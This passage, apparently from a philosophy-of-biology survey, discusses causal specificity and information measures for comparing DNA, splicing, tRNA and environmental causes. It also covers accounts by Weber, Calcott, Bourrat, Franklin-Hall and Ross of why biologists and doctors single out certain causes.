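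This matters most when the figures are close. If one variant made up 90% of the transcripts from each human gene and the other two made up 5% each, splicing would carry only 0.57 bits, less than the 1 bit DNA would carry if the two genes were equally active. The DNA figures also depend on equal probabilities, so they could fall too. But no correction of this kind could put DNA ahead in the fly. Even if a single variant made up 99% of the *DSCAM* transcripts in the brain and the others shared the remaining 1% equally, splicing would carry 0.23 bits, compared with zero for DNA.

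Weber thinks SAD depends so heavily on the chosen population that causes are hard to compare across contexts, a deeper problem that better data wouldn't solve. It is easy to construct a population that favours DNA. For example, if a cell contains transcripts from 10,000 equally active genes, each with three equally common splice variants, DNA carries 13.3 bits and splicing carries 1.6. These figures are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on whether we look at a single heavily spliced gene or at everything the cell transcribes. Waters' definitions depended on the population in the same way.

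In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, Weber says that SAD doesn't represent Waters fairly, because Waters used actual variation only to decide which causes qualify, not to rank them. This reading favors DNA in the human case, where the two genes do differ and their sequences could differ in vastly more ways, but not in the fly's brain, where the DNA of *DSCAM* doesn't vary and so doesn't qualify. Weber accepts that splicing will score higher than DNA in many populations if only actual variation counts. He concludes that anyone who wants to find a special role for genes should measure REL instead.

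### Specificity spread over several causes

In the group of vertebrate adhesion molecules, about 100 genes with 150 variants each give 15,000 possible transcripts. If all are equally likely, there are 13.9 bits of uncertainty about which one we have. Knowing the gene removes slightly less than half of that uncertainty, and knowing how the cell spliced the transcript removes the rest.

Karola Stotz, who also worked on the measure, had already argued for this kind of picture in a 2006 paper whose title describes "distributed specificity" as a break in the central dogma. Stotz and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, generalize this claim. They take biological information to be the storage, transmission and exercise of specificity. They count a causal relationship in biology as informational when it is highly specific, even if it isn't arbitrary in the way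 the match between a codon and its amino acid seems to be. They conclude that biological information is distributed over a wide range of entities and processes, not just nucleic acids.

If DNA carries information because changing it changes the RNA in many different ways, it is hard to deny that splicing factors carry information too. Someone who objects would need to propose a different definition of information, or give a reason to count more of the possible variation in DNA than in splicing.

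However, distributed specificity needn't be spread equally, or over every cause. In an ordinary bacterium the ribosomes and loading enzymes are the same for every protein, so measured by SAD they carry almost no information about which protein the cell makes. The measure still separates them from the mRNA, as Waters wanted. But it groups splicing factors with the nucleic acids, which supports the parity thesis to the extent that the thesis denies genes a role of their own.

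Splicing is an exception to the central dogma if information means SPEC, but not if it means what Crick meant. Splicing factors include proteins, and in the fly they carry up to 15.2 bits about the sequence of an RNA, so some information in the SPEC sense passes from protein to nucleic acid. But Crick was concerned with one sequence determining another. The order of amino acids in a splicing factor doesn't serve as a template for the order of bases in the RNA, and every segment that the cell keeps was copied from the DNA.

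### Calcott on causes that change other causes

We could simply add up the bits in the examples so far, but the figures for single causes can be misleading when causes interact. Many staircases have a light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one always changes whether the light is on. Suppose someone sets both switches by tossing coins. Knowing the position of one switch then doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, so each switch has a SPEC of 0 bits, although together they carry 1 bit. If we hold the top switch still, the bottom one carries 1 bit on its own.

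So SPEC can be zero for something that Woodward's definition clearly counts as a cause, because the calculation averages over the other switch. Calcott calls this kind of comparison competitive, because it scores each cause for the same effect and ranks the causes by score. For some purposes, he recommends a hierarchical analysis of how one cause affects the relationship between another cause and its effect.

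Woodward's radio example shows how the two analyses differ. Suppose the switch is on half the time and the dial has eight equally likely positions, each with its own station. In the competitive analysis, the dial carries 1.5 bits about what we hear and the switch carries 1 bit. With only four stations, each would carry 1 bit. In the hierarchical analysis, the dial carries 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off, and the switch carries 1 bit about which of these two relationships holds.

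Calcott wanted to understand how biologists distinguish instructive from permissive causes in induction, the process by which some cells in an embryo influence what others become. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells in salamanders and produced an embryo with two heads. At first this suggested that the cluster had given its new neighbours detailed instructions. Later experiments showed that the neighbouring cells could already form the parts of a head, and that the cluster had only triggered this ability.

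Calcott tested whether low specificity alone makes such a trigger a permissive cause. He invented a device in which a ball drops through one of two slots, bounces off a pattern of pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots stand for a signal that is present or absent, the pins for the genes, and the buckets for types of cell or tissue. Using simplified physics, he calculated where the ball would land for each of 3,306,664 pin layouts.

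In a competitive analysis the slots score about 0.67 bits and the pins about 0.26, even though there are only two slots and over three million pin layouts. That seems to get the genes' role badly wrong. The analysis averages over the slots, but the pins mainly affect where the ball goes *from each slot*. When Calcott measured how much the pins affect the whole mapping from slots to buckets, he found 5,683 different mappings, and the pins carried about 8.2 bits of information about which one held. That is more than the 8 bits for a radio dial with 256 positions and 256 stations. Measuring the slots' effect on the mapping from pins to buckets would give at most 1 bit, because a cause with two states can't carry more than that.

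Calcott also found that specificity isn't enough to identify a reliable trigger. In his example, a ball dropped into one of two slots lands in a numbered bucket. In one layout, the first slot sends the ball to bucket 1 or 2 and the second sends it to bucket 3 or 4. In another, the first slot always leads to bucket 2 and the second always leads to bucket 3. The choice of slot carries 1 bit in both layouts, but it determines the exact bucket only in the second. Calcott calls this precision, and it holds when the cause leaves no uncertainty about the effect, or H(E|Ĉ) = 0. On his account, a permissive cause is a simple switch that has precise control only because of the background, and the instructive cause sets up that background.

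Applied to embryos, this suggests that DNA is specific for more than the order of amino acids. Changes to the regulatory stretches of DNA, which help determine when and where a gene is active, can alter how cells respond to signals. This is a promising way to extend the case for genes beyond proteins, and it fits the fact that signals vary during development while the DNA stays the same. But the figure of 8.2 bits is for an imaginary machine, and calculating one for a real genome would require a probability distribution over regulatory sequences. Under SAD, the DNA in a single embryo would again have almost no specificity. Calcott also accepts that specificity for how development responds to signals is not specificity for the organism's traits.

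### Bourrat on one-to-one specificity

SPEC also ignores how often changing the cause changes the effect, which could matter to someone planning an experiment. Bourrat imagines two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has four alleles, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two alleles, one of which gives resistance. If the alleles in each strain are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both. But replacing the allele with a different one chosen at random changes resistance two-thirds of the time in the first strain and every time in the second.

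To capture this, Bourrat adapts a quantity called variation of information:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the effect when we know the cause, and an unreliable dial raises it. The second is the uncertainty about the cause when we know the effect, and redundant dial positions raise it. When both are zero, the mapping is bijective, so a *lower* figure means a more specific cause. The figure is 1 bit in the first strain, because knowing that a bacterium is resistant still leaves two possible alleles, and zero in the second strain.

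This is close to the "one cause, one effect" sense of specificity that Woodward had distinguished from INF, but Bourrat applies it to the values of a variable, whereas Woodward had mainly applied it to whole variables. Causes with more states tend to have a higher VI for that reason alone, so Bourrat divides VI by the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about cause and effect together. The result ranges from 0, for a one-to-one correspondence between the values of cause and effect, to 1, for a cause that carries no information about the effect.

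He then returns to polymerase and DNA, with polymerase present half the time:

| Equally likely DNA sequences | DNA | Polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

With four sequences, SPEC gives a tie, but polymerase is more one-to-one than DNA. DNA becomes the more one-to-one cause once there are ten or more sequences. As the number of sequences grows, the figure for polymerase approaches 1, because its presence does not determine which of many RNAs the cell will make. The figure for DNA falls toward 0.5 but no lower, because half the time there is no polymerase and every sequence has the same result, no RNA. If polymerase were nearly always present, the figure for DNA would approach zero.

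So for any realistic number of possible sequences, DNA does better than polymerase on both measures. This strengthens the case for DNA over polymerase, but not over splicing in the fly's brain, because Weber describes the mapping from splicing states to *DSCAM* proteins as a bijection with 38,016 states on each side.

*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat 2019) uses the two measures together to defend the competitive approach. On Bourrat's view, a permissive cause carries less mutual information and is less one-to-one than the other causes of the same effect, while an instructive cause ranks higher on both measures. In the radio example, the dial is instructive and the switch permissive only if the dial has at least ten positions. With eight, the dial carries more information but the switch is slightly more one-to-one, and Bourrat says that the distinction then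 loses its appeal.

In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott replied that this use of formal measures is unclear and unmotivated, and that Bourrat had given no good reason to think the measures track what interests biologists. Bourrat responded and denied, among other things, that the imaginary pin device is a better model than an extended version of the radio.

The dispute is partly about which examples to start from. Bourrat begins with a textbook case in which a signal from the developing eye makes nearby tissue form a lens. There the signal is instructive, and the molecules that support the tissue are permissive. Calcott begins with signals that trigger an ability the cells already have, so for him the signal is permissive and the instructions come from the genome. Bourrat is right that precision is one half of what he measures, since it concerns only the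 first term of VI. But Calcott seems right that a score for each cause, averaged over the others, doesn't explain why a simple signal can have a precise effect.

Another weakness of the one-to-one measure is that it depends on how finely we describe the cause. In Bourrat's first strain, we could group the two alleles for resistance together and the other two together, so that the gene had only two states, "resistant type" and "non-resistant type". It would still carry 1 bit, but VI would fall to zero, as in the second strain. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz had proposed choosing the description in roughly this way, by merging states as long as the mutual information stays at its maximum. Bourrat thinks this works for a single experiment but not for a wider research programme, because researchers who compare many strains need to count the same kind of physical change each time, here a change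 from one allele to another.

Merging states like this makes the cause proportional to its effect, in Woodward's terms. Suppose the pigeon trained to peck at red sees scarlet, crimson, blue and green cards equally often. The exact shade and the simpler variable "red or not red" both carry 1 bit of information about whether it pecks, so the extra detail adds no control. But the exact shade has a VI of 1 bit, while the simpler variable has a VI of zero. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) builds on the work of both Griffiths's group and Bourrat, and uses one information measure for proportionality and another for causal power or influence.

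In the genetic code, describing an mRNA by its bases leaves 1.79 bits of redundancy per codon, if all 61 codons are equally likely. Grouping the codons by amino acid removes that redundancy and keeps all 4.14 bits of control over the protein, so it is the more proportional description. But mutations change bases, so a biologist who wants to predict a mutation's effect has to start from the bases.

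## Weber on biologically normal interventions, 2013 to 2017

Weber's main objection to INF is that we could make any protein without touching the mRNA, by changing which amino acid each tRNA carries. For example, a short mRNA with the codons GCU, GCU and AAA gives alanine, alanine, lysine under the standard code. A single change to the code could assign any amino acid to GCU and any to AAA, but the first two positions would always match, so only 20 × 20 = 400 of the 8,000 possible chains could be made. Weber therefore imagines changing the tRNAs after every ribosome cycle, that is, each time the ribosome adds an amino acid. The two GCU codons can then stand for different amino acids, and all 8,000 chains become possible. Even poly-U, which normally gives only phenylalanine, could give every chain of its length.

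No cell does this, but INF depends only on what would happen under possible interventions. By that standard, tRNA is as specific for the protein's sequence as mRNA is. The mapping is one-to-one if we record only which amino acid each codon gets, whereas many mRNAs give the same protein. mRNA keeps a small advantage because changing it can also change the protein's length, though Weber suspects that some further trick could remove this advantage. The same argument works for the loading enzymes. So INF alone doesn't distinguish the molecules that biologists call information from those they call machinery.

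One possible reply is that mRNA needs a smaller change. Altering one mRNA molecule once is enough to make many copies of a new protein, while using tRNA means replacing many molecules repeatedly. This reply could appeal to Lewis, who counted only "not-too-distant" alterations, but he needed that restriction for cases with a backup cause, such as Billy's rock. tRNA isn't a backup for mRNA, because the cell needs both. Weber asks why the size of the change should matter to an explanation, and he finds no answer in Lewis or in Laura Franklin-Hall's account.

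Adding Waters' test of actual variation excludes the tRNA example, since tRNAs don't vary in this way in any cell. But it also excludes mRNA in a cell that makes only one protein, and the DNA of *DSCAM* in a fly's brain. Weber wanted a criterion that recognizes the role of nucleic acids in these cases too. Such a criterion has to count some changes that never happen, but not all.

### Relevant and irrelevant possibilities

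Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, describe a student who gets an F on a test and wonders how she could have avoided it. She wouldn't have got the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All of this may be true, but only the drinking is worth thinking about. They argue that the causal structure includes everything we *could* change to get a different outcome, and that calling something "the" cause identifies what we *should* change.

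On their account, people mostly consider what would have happened if something abnormal had been normal. They cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a Mr Jones, who dies in a traffic accident on his way home. When participants read that he had left work early, they tended to think "if only he had left at his regular time". When they read that he had taken an unusual scenic route, they tended to think "if only he had taken his regular route".

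Weber takes from Hitchcock and Knobe the idea that some counterfactuals are more relevant than others, but the analogy is weak. Mr Jones's mourners imagine something usual in place of something unusual, whereas a biologist who asks what a healthy gene would have produced with a different base imagines a mutation in place of something usual. Hitchcock and Knobe say that people seldom imagine changes of this second kind. Their evidence therefore gives Weber's proposal little support, and the proposal needs a justification from biology.

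Weber first made the proposal in a 2013 preprint. In the 2017 version, a biologically normal intervention is an intervention in Woodward's sense that meets two further conditions:

1. Natural processes, such as spontaneous mutation or copying errors, could also bring about the change.
2. The organism, or whatever living thing we are considering, can survive the change.

An intervention is biologically normal if a natural process could have had the same result, even if a genetic engineer carried it out. It need not be common or good. Weber's discussion note *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* is slightly stricter, because it requires that natural processes have a non-negligible probability of producing the change and that the rest of the organism keep functioning normally.

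The tRNA intervention fails this test however we carry it out. Replacing all of a cell's tRNAs of one kind changes nearly every protein the cell makes and kills it. The cell could survive if we replaced only the molecules the ribosome is about to use and removed the replacements straight afterwards, but no known natural process does this.

### Weber's selection procedure

Weber thinks biologists select causes of a protein's sequence in three steps:

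1. List everything that causes the sequence.
2. Keep the causes that biologically normal interventions can change.
3. From these, choose the causes with the highest specificity.

The main candidates come out as follows:

| Cause | Can it vary normally? | Sequences it can produce | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Yes, through mutation | Vast numbers | Yes |
| mRNA | Yes, a cell can survive having one mRNA in place of another | Vast numbers | Yes |
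| Splicing agents | Yes, they differ between cells | Several hundred for some genes, 38,016 for *DSCAM* | No |
| tRNAs and loading enzymes | No | None by normal changes | No |

The last row is a little too strict. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* survive with a mutant tRNA that inserts an amino acid at a stop codon. It would be safer to keep tRNAs at step 2 and drop them at step 3, because cells can survive only a few such changes. DNA and mRNA would still rank highest, but the procedure would then rank the translation machinery lower by degree instead of excluding it altogether.

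Weber's procedure improves on Waters in cells where nothing varies. The mRNA in a reticulocyte could have had a different base, as it does in sickle cell disease, so it has the same role there as in any other cell. The procedure also handles the random stretch of synthetic DNA that was a problem for Maynard Smith. The stretch has no history of selection, but it can mutate like any other DNA.

Weber restricts the possibilities because biology is largely about how organisms stay alive, grow, reproduce and evolve, and only changes that living things can undergo, not contrived ones, matter to those questions. He allows that some biologists want to know how to make things instead. Schultz's laboratory, which engineers tRNAs, is an example. The restriction isn't justified for that kind of work, because a wider range of changes is relevant, and tRNA then becomes a much more specific cause.

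### Splicing with the transcript held fixed

Splicing is the most serious rival because it passes step 2. Griffiths and colleagues argued that the splicing machinery changes over evolutionary time, so its biologically normal variation is greater than what we observe in any one population. If we count the sequences DNA might have had, it seems only fair to count the variants splicing might have produced.

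In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber replies with details of how splicing works. The spliceosome recognises each intron, a stretch that it removes, by three signals in the RNA:

- The sequence AGGURAGU, where R is A or G, marks the start of the intron. The cut comes after the first AG.
- The sequence YURAC, where Y is C or U, lies inside the intron.
- A run of Cs and Us, then any base, then CAG, marks the end. The second cut comes after this CAG.

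Suppose the splicing enzymes changed so that they recognised different signals. To find out what splicing itself contributes, we have to hold the transcript fixed. A transcript that has one set of signals in the right places is very unlikely to have another complete set as well, so the altered enzymes would stop splicing it rather than produce new variants. By a rough calculation, a signal as precise as AGGURAGU occurs only about once in every 33,000 bases of random sequence, and alternative splicing needs many signals in useful positions.

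Weber considers several other sources of variation. Evolution can repeat, shuffle or invert the segments of a gene, and a mutation can turn a near-signal into a working one, but these all change the transcript. The spliceosome also sometimes cuts at a near-signal by mistake, but this is too rare and haphazard to add much variation. Enzymes that changed their target after every cut could produce a vast number of variants, but this is the same trick as the one with tRNA. Weber writes "What you see is what you get" and concludes that splicing has no hidden potential.

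Weber seems right about enzymes with entirely new targets, but a change in splicing could also affect which of the *existing* signals a cell uses. Cells can make 38,016 variants of *DSCAM* by keeping one segment from each of four groups, which contain 12, 48, 33 and 2 segments. Another twenty segments are normally always kept. If changes to regulatory proteins could make a cell leave out any two of those twenty, there would be 190 possible pairs to omit, and splicing could give about 7.2 million variants, or 22.8 bits instead of 15.2. Many of the resulting proteins wouldn't work, but the same is true of many mutants that Weber counts on the DNA side. His argument puts a limit on the normal variation in splicing, but that limit may be well above the number of variants that cells make now.

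### How many mutations to count

For DNA, Weber begins with a coding sequence of 999 bases, which gives a protein of 333 amino acids. There are 20³³³ possible proteins of that length, so the DNA carries 333 × log₂ 20 = 1,439 bits if they are all equally likely. (Weber's own figure is 1,441.6, a small slip.)

Critics could object that nearly all of these proteins will never exist. Weber therefore also counts only the proteins that we get by substituting amino acids at two places. There are 333 × 332 / 2 = 55,278 pairs of places, and he allows 20 × 20 combinations at each pair:

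log₂(55,278 × 400) = 24.4 bits.

That is about 22 million proteins, compared with 38,016 splice variants, or 15.2 bits, for *DSCAM*. Weber thinks two such mutations could easily happen within a few generations, so the comparison doesn't depend on long periods of evolution.

The figure is too high for two point mutations (changes to single bases), because changing one base can't turn a codon into a codon for every other amino acid. A sequence of 999 bases has only about 4.5 million versions that differ from it at exactly two bases, so DNA carries at most 22.1 bits. Every codon is one base away from codons for at least four other amino acids, so two mutations can give at least 880,000 proteins, or 19.8 bits.

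The figure for DNA is still higher than the observed figure for splicing, and a fairer comparison would widen the gap. Weber compares splicing in *DSCAM* with mutations in an average gene, but the coding sequence of *DSCAM* is about 6,000 bases long. For that length, two point mutations give between 24.9 and 27.3 bits, which is more than splicing gives even if the cell can leave out two extra segments.

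The assumption of equal probabilities is a bigger problem. Weber criticised Griffiths and colleagues for treating all splice variants as equally common, but he treats all the mutants as equally likely in his own calculation. In a real population, almost every copy of the gene might have the original sequence. If one copy in a thousand were a double mutant, and all 4.5 million double mutants were equally likely, the DNA would carry only about 0.03 bits. The figure of 24.4 bits therefore reflects how many different proteins mutation could produce, not how much uncertainty about the protein there normally is.

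Weber could reply that he is deliberately measuring possibilities. In a 2017 conference paper, he stops using bits and counts the states that a cause and its effect can take, leaving probabilities aside because they are hard to estimate. This avoids the inconsistency but loses SPEC's main advantage over counting, which was its use of probabilities.

### Function, survival and lethal mutations

Weber admits that his account makes some causal explanations in biology "infected by teleology", meaning that they depend on what things are for. On his view, tRNAs and loading enzymes have the function of keeping the genetic code constant, while genes and mRNAs have no function of keeping their own sequences constant. He argues that we can accept this without choosing a theory of biological function, because keeping the code stable is part of what tRNAs are for whether functions are adaptations, dispositions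 that help an organism survive, or contributions to what a larger system can do.

The claim about genes is less secure, because cells have enzymes that proofread and repair DNA. However, Weber doesn't need that claim, only the fact that an organism can often survive a change in one gene but can rarely survive a general change in its code. This fact doesn't depend on what anyone wants, or even on a theory of function.

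The survival condition means that the special role of nucleic acids can't be seen in the chemistry of protein synthesis alone. The cell extract in the poly-U experiment wasn't alive, so we could apply the condition only by considering the cells that the extract came from.

*How norms make causes* (2014) gives norms a much larger role. It treats genetic and environmental causes of disease as ontologically on a par, and uses the history of cancer research and genetics to argue that norms explain how people choose between them. Weber has a good answer to this for protein sequences, since whether a cell survives doesn't depend on our norms. But he hasn't shown that his procedure would favour genes as causes of cancer.

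Lethal mutations change a protein's sequence in the same way as harmless ones, but they kill the organism, so they aren't biologically normal by Weber's definition. In a footnote, he makes an exception for them by asking us to imagine that something else supplies the function the mutation destroyed or cancels its harmful effect. A defender of parity could ask why we may imagine this for a broken gene but not for a cell with altered tRNAs. Weber answers that the cell with a lethal mutation is much closer to normal functioning than one whose code changes after every ribosome cycle.

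That may be true, but it is a difference of degree, and the survival condition was supposed to be a yes-or-no test, so the exception looks ad hoc. Weber doesn't need it to compare DNA with splicing. If nine out of ten double mutants were lethal and we left them out, the figure for DNA would fall by only 3.3 bits and would still be higher than the observed splicing figure for *DSCAM*.

In the conference paper, Weber calls biological normality "a difficult concept" and tries a graded concept of biological possibility instead. He adapts a logic by Maximilian Huber in which a genome is more possible the fewer mutations or rearrangements separate it from an existing genome. Substituting two amino acids takes two changes to the DNA. Making the same protein by changing tRNAs takes at least four changes, because each tRNA has to be changed back before the ribosome reads the next codon. The intervention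 would also have to replace every tRNA of that kind in the cell or catch exactly the right molecule. The tRNA intervention is therefore possible, but less so than mutation.

This removes the need for a sharp line between normal and abnormal changes. But Huber's logic covers only DNA sequences, and Weber assumes, without showing, that it could be extended to tRNAs and spliceosomes. He also makes the size of the change important again. He had earlier asked why size should matter to an explanation, and a way of measuring it doesn't answer that question.

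### Timescale

Griffiths and colleagues had pointed out that we need to choose a timescale before we can say which variation is relevant, and Weber accepts that biological possibility depends on the timescale. His result for *DSCAM* depends on allowing two mutations. With only one point mutation, a coding sequence of 6,000 bases has 18,000 alternatives, so DNA carries at most 14.1 bits, less than the 15.2 bits for splicing. With two mutations, DNA carries more than splicing. Most genes have far fewer splice variants, so for them a single mutation is enough for DNA to carry more.

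Which mutations we count matters more if we ask about development within one animal. When two neurons in a fly's brain have different *DSCAM* proteins, the reason is usually splicing and rarely a mutation. Weber gets a large range for DNA by including mutations that could have happened in the "immediate ancestors" of the cell or organism, and some of these would predate the fly. Including them makes sense if we want to know why this fly has these proteins rather than the ones another fly might have had, but they have little to do with why its neurons differ from each other.

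Weber replies to such worries that every causal explanation has to choose which alternatives are relevant. When we ask why Willy robbed the bank, for example, we want to know why he didn't get a job, not why he didn't rob the dairy. This is a fair point, but a defender of parity can accept it and add that DNA comes first because we are interested in one set of alternatives. Northcott's objection to Waters' choice of population also applies to Weber's choice of timescale.

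### From protein sequences to traits

The philosopher Frédérique Théry objected to Weber that the parity thesis was about how a whole organism develops, but he was now discussing how a cell makes proteins. Weber answered that protein synthesis is part of development, so anything with a special role in protein synthesis also has a special role in development.

The answer rebuts the claim that genes have no distinctive role *anywhere* in development. It doesn't show that genes are the most specific causes of body size, behaviour or disease, which is what many people took talk of genetic programs to mean. A cause can influence one step in a process without influencing the next, as in Lewis's example of the neuroscientist.

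Applying the three steps to a trait shows how much this matters. In turtles whose sex depends on temperature, the list of causes includes both genes and nest temperature. Nest temperature varies naturally, and embryos survive across a range of temperatures, so it passes step 2. Sex has only two values here, so no cause can carry more than 1 bit of information about it, and temperature carries most of that over the normal range. The procedure therefore selects the environment as the cause of sex in these turtles, even though it selects DNA when the effect is the sequence of a protein.

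A defender of genes might resist this result by appealing to the wording of Weber's natural-process condition. Weber's examples are all sources of genetic variation, and he says that the "etc." ending his list covers all known natural causes of genetic variation. If only those causes counted, changes in temperature could never qualify, but then the definition would decide in advance whether genes come first. It would also exclude differences in splicing between cells with the same DNA, which Weber includes. So he needs the broader reading, on which changes in temperature, food or the presence of predators are biologically normal as long as the organism survives them. On that reading, whether genes come first has to be worked out separately for each trait.

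## Whether specificity explains why scientists pick a cause, 2015 to 2026

Waters wanted specificity to justify singling out DNA among the causes of a protein, and also to help explain why "so much research attention is centered on DNA". The second claim is about what biologists do, so it could be false even if DNA is the most specific cause of a protein's sequence. Sex determination in turtles seems to count against it, since biologists readily name nest temperature as the cause of a turtle's sex, an effect with only two values.

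### Franklin-Hall on cost and stability

Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, proposes an explanation of causal selection that doesn't mention specificity. She thinks Waters leaves out the hard part, explaining why biologists choose the populations they do. People also select causes with no population in view. When a brick breaks a window, they mention the brick and not the absence of a wall in front of the window, though a wall would have protected it. Waters' defenders could reply that the speaker tacitly has some population in mind, but Franklin-Hall thinks this makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

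On her account, a good explanation provides the most stability for the least detail. She measures detail by how many possibilities an explanation rules out, so "the nest was cool" is less detailed than "the nest was at 24.31 °C".

An explanation provides a stability boost. To measure it, we imagine worlds that differ from ours by small physical changes some time before the event, and count those in which the event still happens. We then restore the proposed cause in every world that lost it, let events continue and count again. The boost is the increase in the count, and the best explanation has the highest ratio of boost to cost.

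One of her examples is sex in turtles and mammals. Cool nests produce male turtles and warm ones produce females. The genes matter too, since in crocodiles moderate temperatures give males and both extremes give females. In mammals a Y chromosome normally makes the embryo male, but some changes in the womb would make an embryo with a Y chromosome develop as a female. Suppose we take one male of each kind and consider 100 nearby worlds. With invented figures, the results might be:

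| Animal | Cause put back | Male before | Male after | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Cool nest | 50 | 98 | 48 |
| Turtle | Its genes for responding to temperature | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| Mammal | Y chromosome | 50 | 98 | 48 |
| Mammal | Normal conditions in the womb | 50 | 51 | 1 |

The turtle's egg could easily have lain in a warmer part of the nest, so restoring the cool temperature makes a big difference. Its genes are the same in nearly all nearby possible worlds, so restoring them makes little difference. The same rule therefore favours the environment in turtles and a chromosome in mammals. Franklin-Hall concludes that Mill was wrong to call such choices capricious, and that a general preference for genes is also wrong.

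Her account often favours causes that act like switches, with only a few possible states, over causes that act like dials, with many. When a vervet monkey hides after a neighbour gives the alarm call for eagles, biologists cite the call and leave out the monkey's nerves and muscles. The call takes few words to describe and might easily not have happened. A dial's position takes more information to state, because it rules out thousands of other positions. That extra detail seems worth including only when the effect is equally detailed, as the exact order of amino acids in a protein is. Specificity would then matter for some effects and not for others.

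The weak point in Franklin-Hall's account is that its results depend on which worlds count as nearby. She leaves open whether anything objective settles that, although she criticises Waters for not explaining the choice of population. If we allow more drastic changes, the turtle's genes will be missing from more of the nearby worlds, and the genes' boost will rise. Weber's account has a similar problem with timescale.

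Weber objects that causal economy can't separate mRNA from tRNA. It can in one respect, because a ribosome might easily have bound a different mRNA, whereas the cell's tRNAs would carry the same amino acids in practically every nearby world. But the order in which loaded tRNAs reach the ribosome determines the protein just as well, and it takes no more information to describe than the mRNA does. Franklin-Hall would probably have to accept both explanations, as she does for a fire in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, where we can cite either the oxygen or the failure of the equipment that removes it. Accepting both is sensible for the factory, but it doesn't give Weber the contrast he wanted between information and machinery.

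### Ross on control

Ross starts from medicine in *Causal Control*, a paper she first posted in 2015. Doctors agree that vitamin C deficiency causes scurvy and that a particular bacterium causes tuberculosis. If they selected causes capriciously, it would be hard to explain why they agree, or why acting on the selected causes has prevented so much disease. Ross argues that doctors select causes because they give control over a disease. Although this goal is practical, whether a factor gives such control is a matter of fact.

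Before selecting a cause, we need to say exactly what we want to explain. If a patient asks why she has a pulsing ringing in her right ear, she may be asking why it is in that ear rather than the left, why it pulses rather than staying steady, or why she has any ringing at all. These questions can have different answers. For diseases, the usual contrast is between a living patient having the disease and not having it.

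Ross, in *Causal Explanation in Biology*, a chapter due to appear in 2026, sets three standards for the causes that explain such a contrast:

- **Minimal control.** The factor must meet Woodward's definition of a cause. Exposure to the measles virus does. Oxygen doesn't, for the same reason that it couldn't explain a living guinea pig's coat colour.
- **Ideal control.** The control should be fast, strong and stable. Some reactions in the body would take years without an enzyme, which is too slow to matter to a patient. A lack of vitamin C makes scurvy very likely, whatever the climate or the person's exercise habits. A poor diet is a weaker cause of heart disease, so doctors add genes and exercise to the explanation.
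- **More control.** An explanation improves if it includes intermediate steps at which we could also intervene. In some bacteria, lactose switches on a group of genes by binding to a repressor, a protein that otherwise keeps RNA polymerase off the promoter. Someone who knows this could act on the repressor instead of the lactose. Measles vaccines use an intermediate step too, since they don't prevent exposure to the virus but act on the immune cells that keep it from taking hold.

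Meeting the first standard is necessary but not sufficient for a factor to be picked as the cause. Losing sleep makes people more susceptible to flu, so it gives some control over the disease, but nobody calls it the cause of flu.

Ross's list of ideals doesn't include Woodward's fine-grained specificity. She says the list is incomplete, so she could add it, but her examples don't seem to need it. The earlier paper calls for "specific" control, but it mainly discusses specificity as a question of whether all cases of a disease have the same cause. This is close to the sense that interested Bradford Hill.

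Ross's standards explain well why doctors agree when one cause is fast, strong and stable, as with scurvy. They help less when they favor different causes. Ross accepts that trade-offs may arise but doesn't say how to weigh a fast, weak cause against a slow, strong one, so the choice could still depend on people's interests.

### When a switch is the better answer

Suppose a medicine could ease the symptoms of tuberculosis in a hundred steps but could never cure it. The medicine would give finer control over how ill a patient feels than the bacterium does, since the bacterium is just present or absent. Doctors would still be right to name the bacterium as the cause, because only removing it rids the patient of the disease. Ross treats control over whether a disease is present as the requirement, and control over its degree as an added advantage.

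*Causal selection in context* uses phenylketonuria (PKU) as a counterexample to Waters. People with PKU have mutations in a gene called *PAH* that stop them from properly breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. They can suffer severe cognitive impairment if they eat a normal diet. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a person eats, but the particular mutation predicts severity poorly. Diet and gene both actually vary, and diet is the more specific cause of severity, yet people call PKU a genetic disease.

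A simple model shows how much depends on the choice of effect. Let the gene either work or not, with equal probability, and let the diet contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of phenylalanine, also with equal probability. Severity equals the number of units if the gene doesn't work, and is zero if it does. The specificity of each cause, measured as SPEC, is then:

| Effect | Gene | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, from 0 to 3 | 0.55 bits | 0.80 bits |
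| Some symptoms or none | 0.55 bits | 0.20 bits |

The diet is the more specific cause of severity, but the gene is the more specific cause of whether someone has symptoms. If everyone eats at least one unit, as nearly everyone does without treatment, the gene alone determines who has symptoms. Doctors who single out the gene may therefore be answering Ross's usual question about presence and absence, rather than passing over a more specific cause of the same effect.

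It isn't clear that doctors single out the gene as the cause of PKU. Ross says they explain the disease by both the gene and the diet, and the main treatment is a diet low in phenylalanine. The name "genetic disease" is weak evidence against her, because it could just describe how PKU runs in families.

*Causal selection in context* also cites Huntington's disease, in which both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent. The mutation also varies in length. It is an expanded run of a repeated group of three bases, and people with more repeats tend to fall ill younger. So the gene has some specificity for the age at which the disease starts, but doctors only need to know whether the mutation is present to explain why one sibling develops the disease and another never does.

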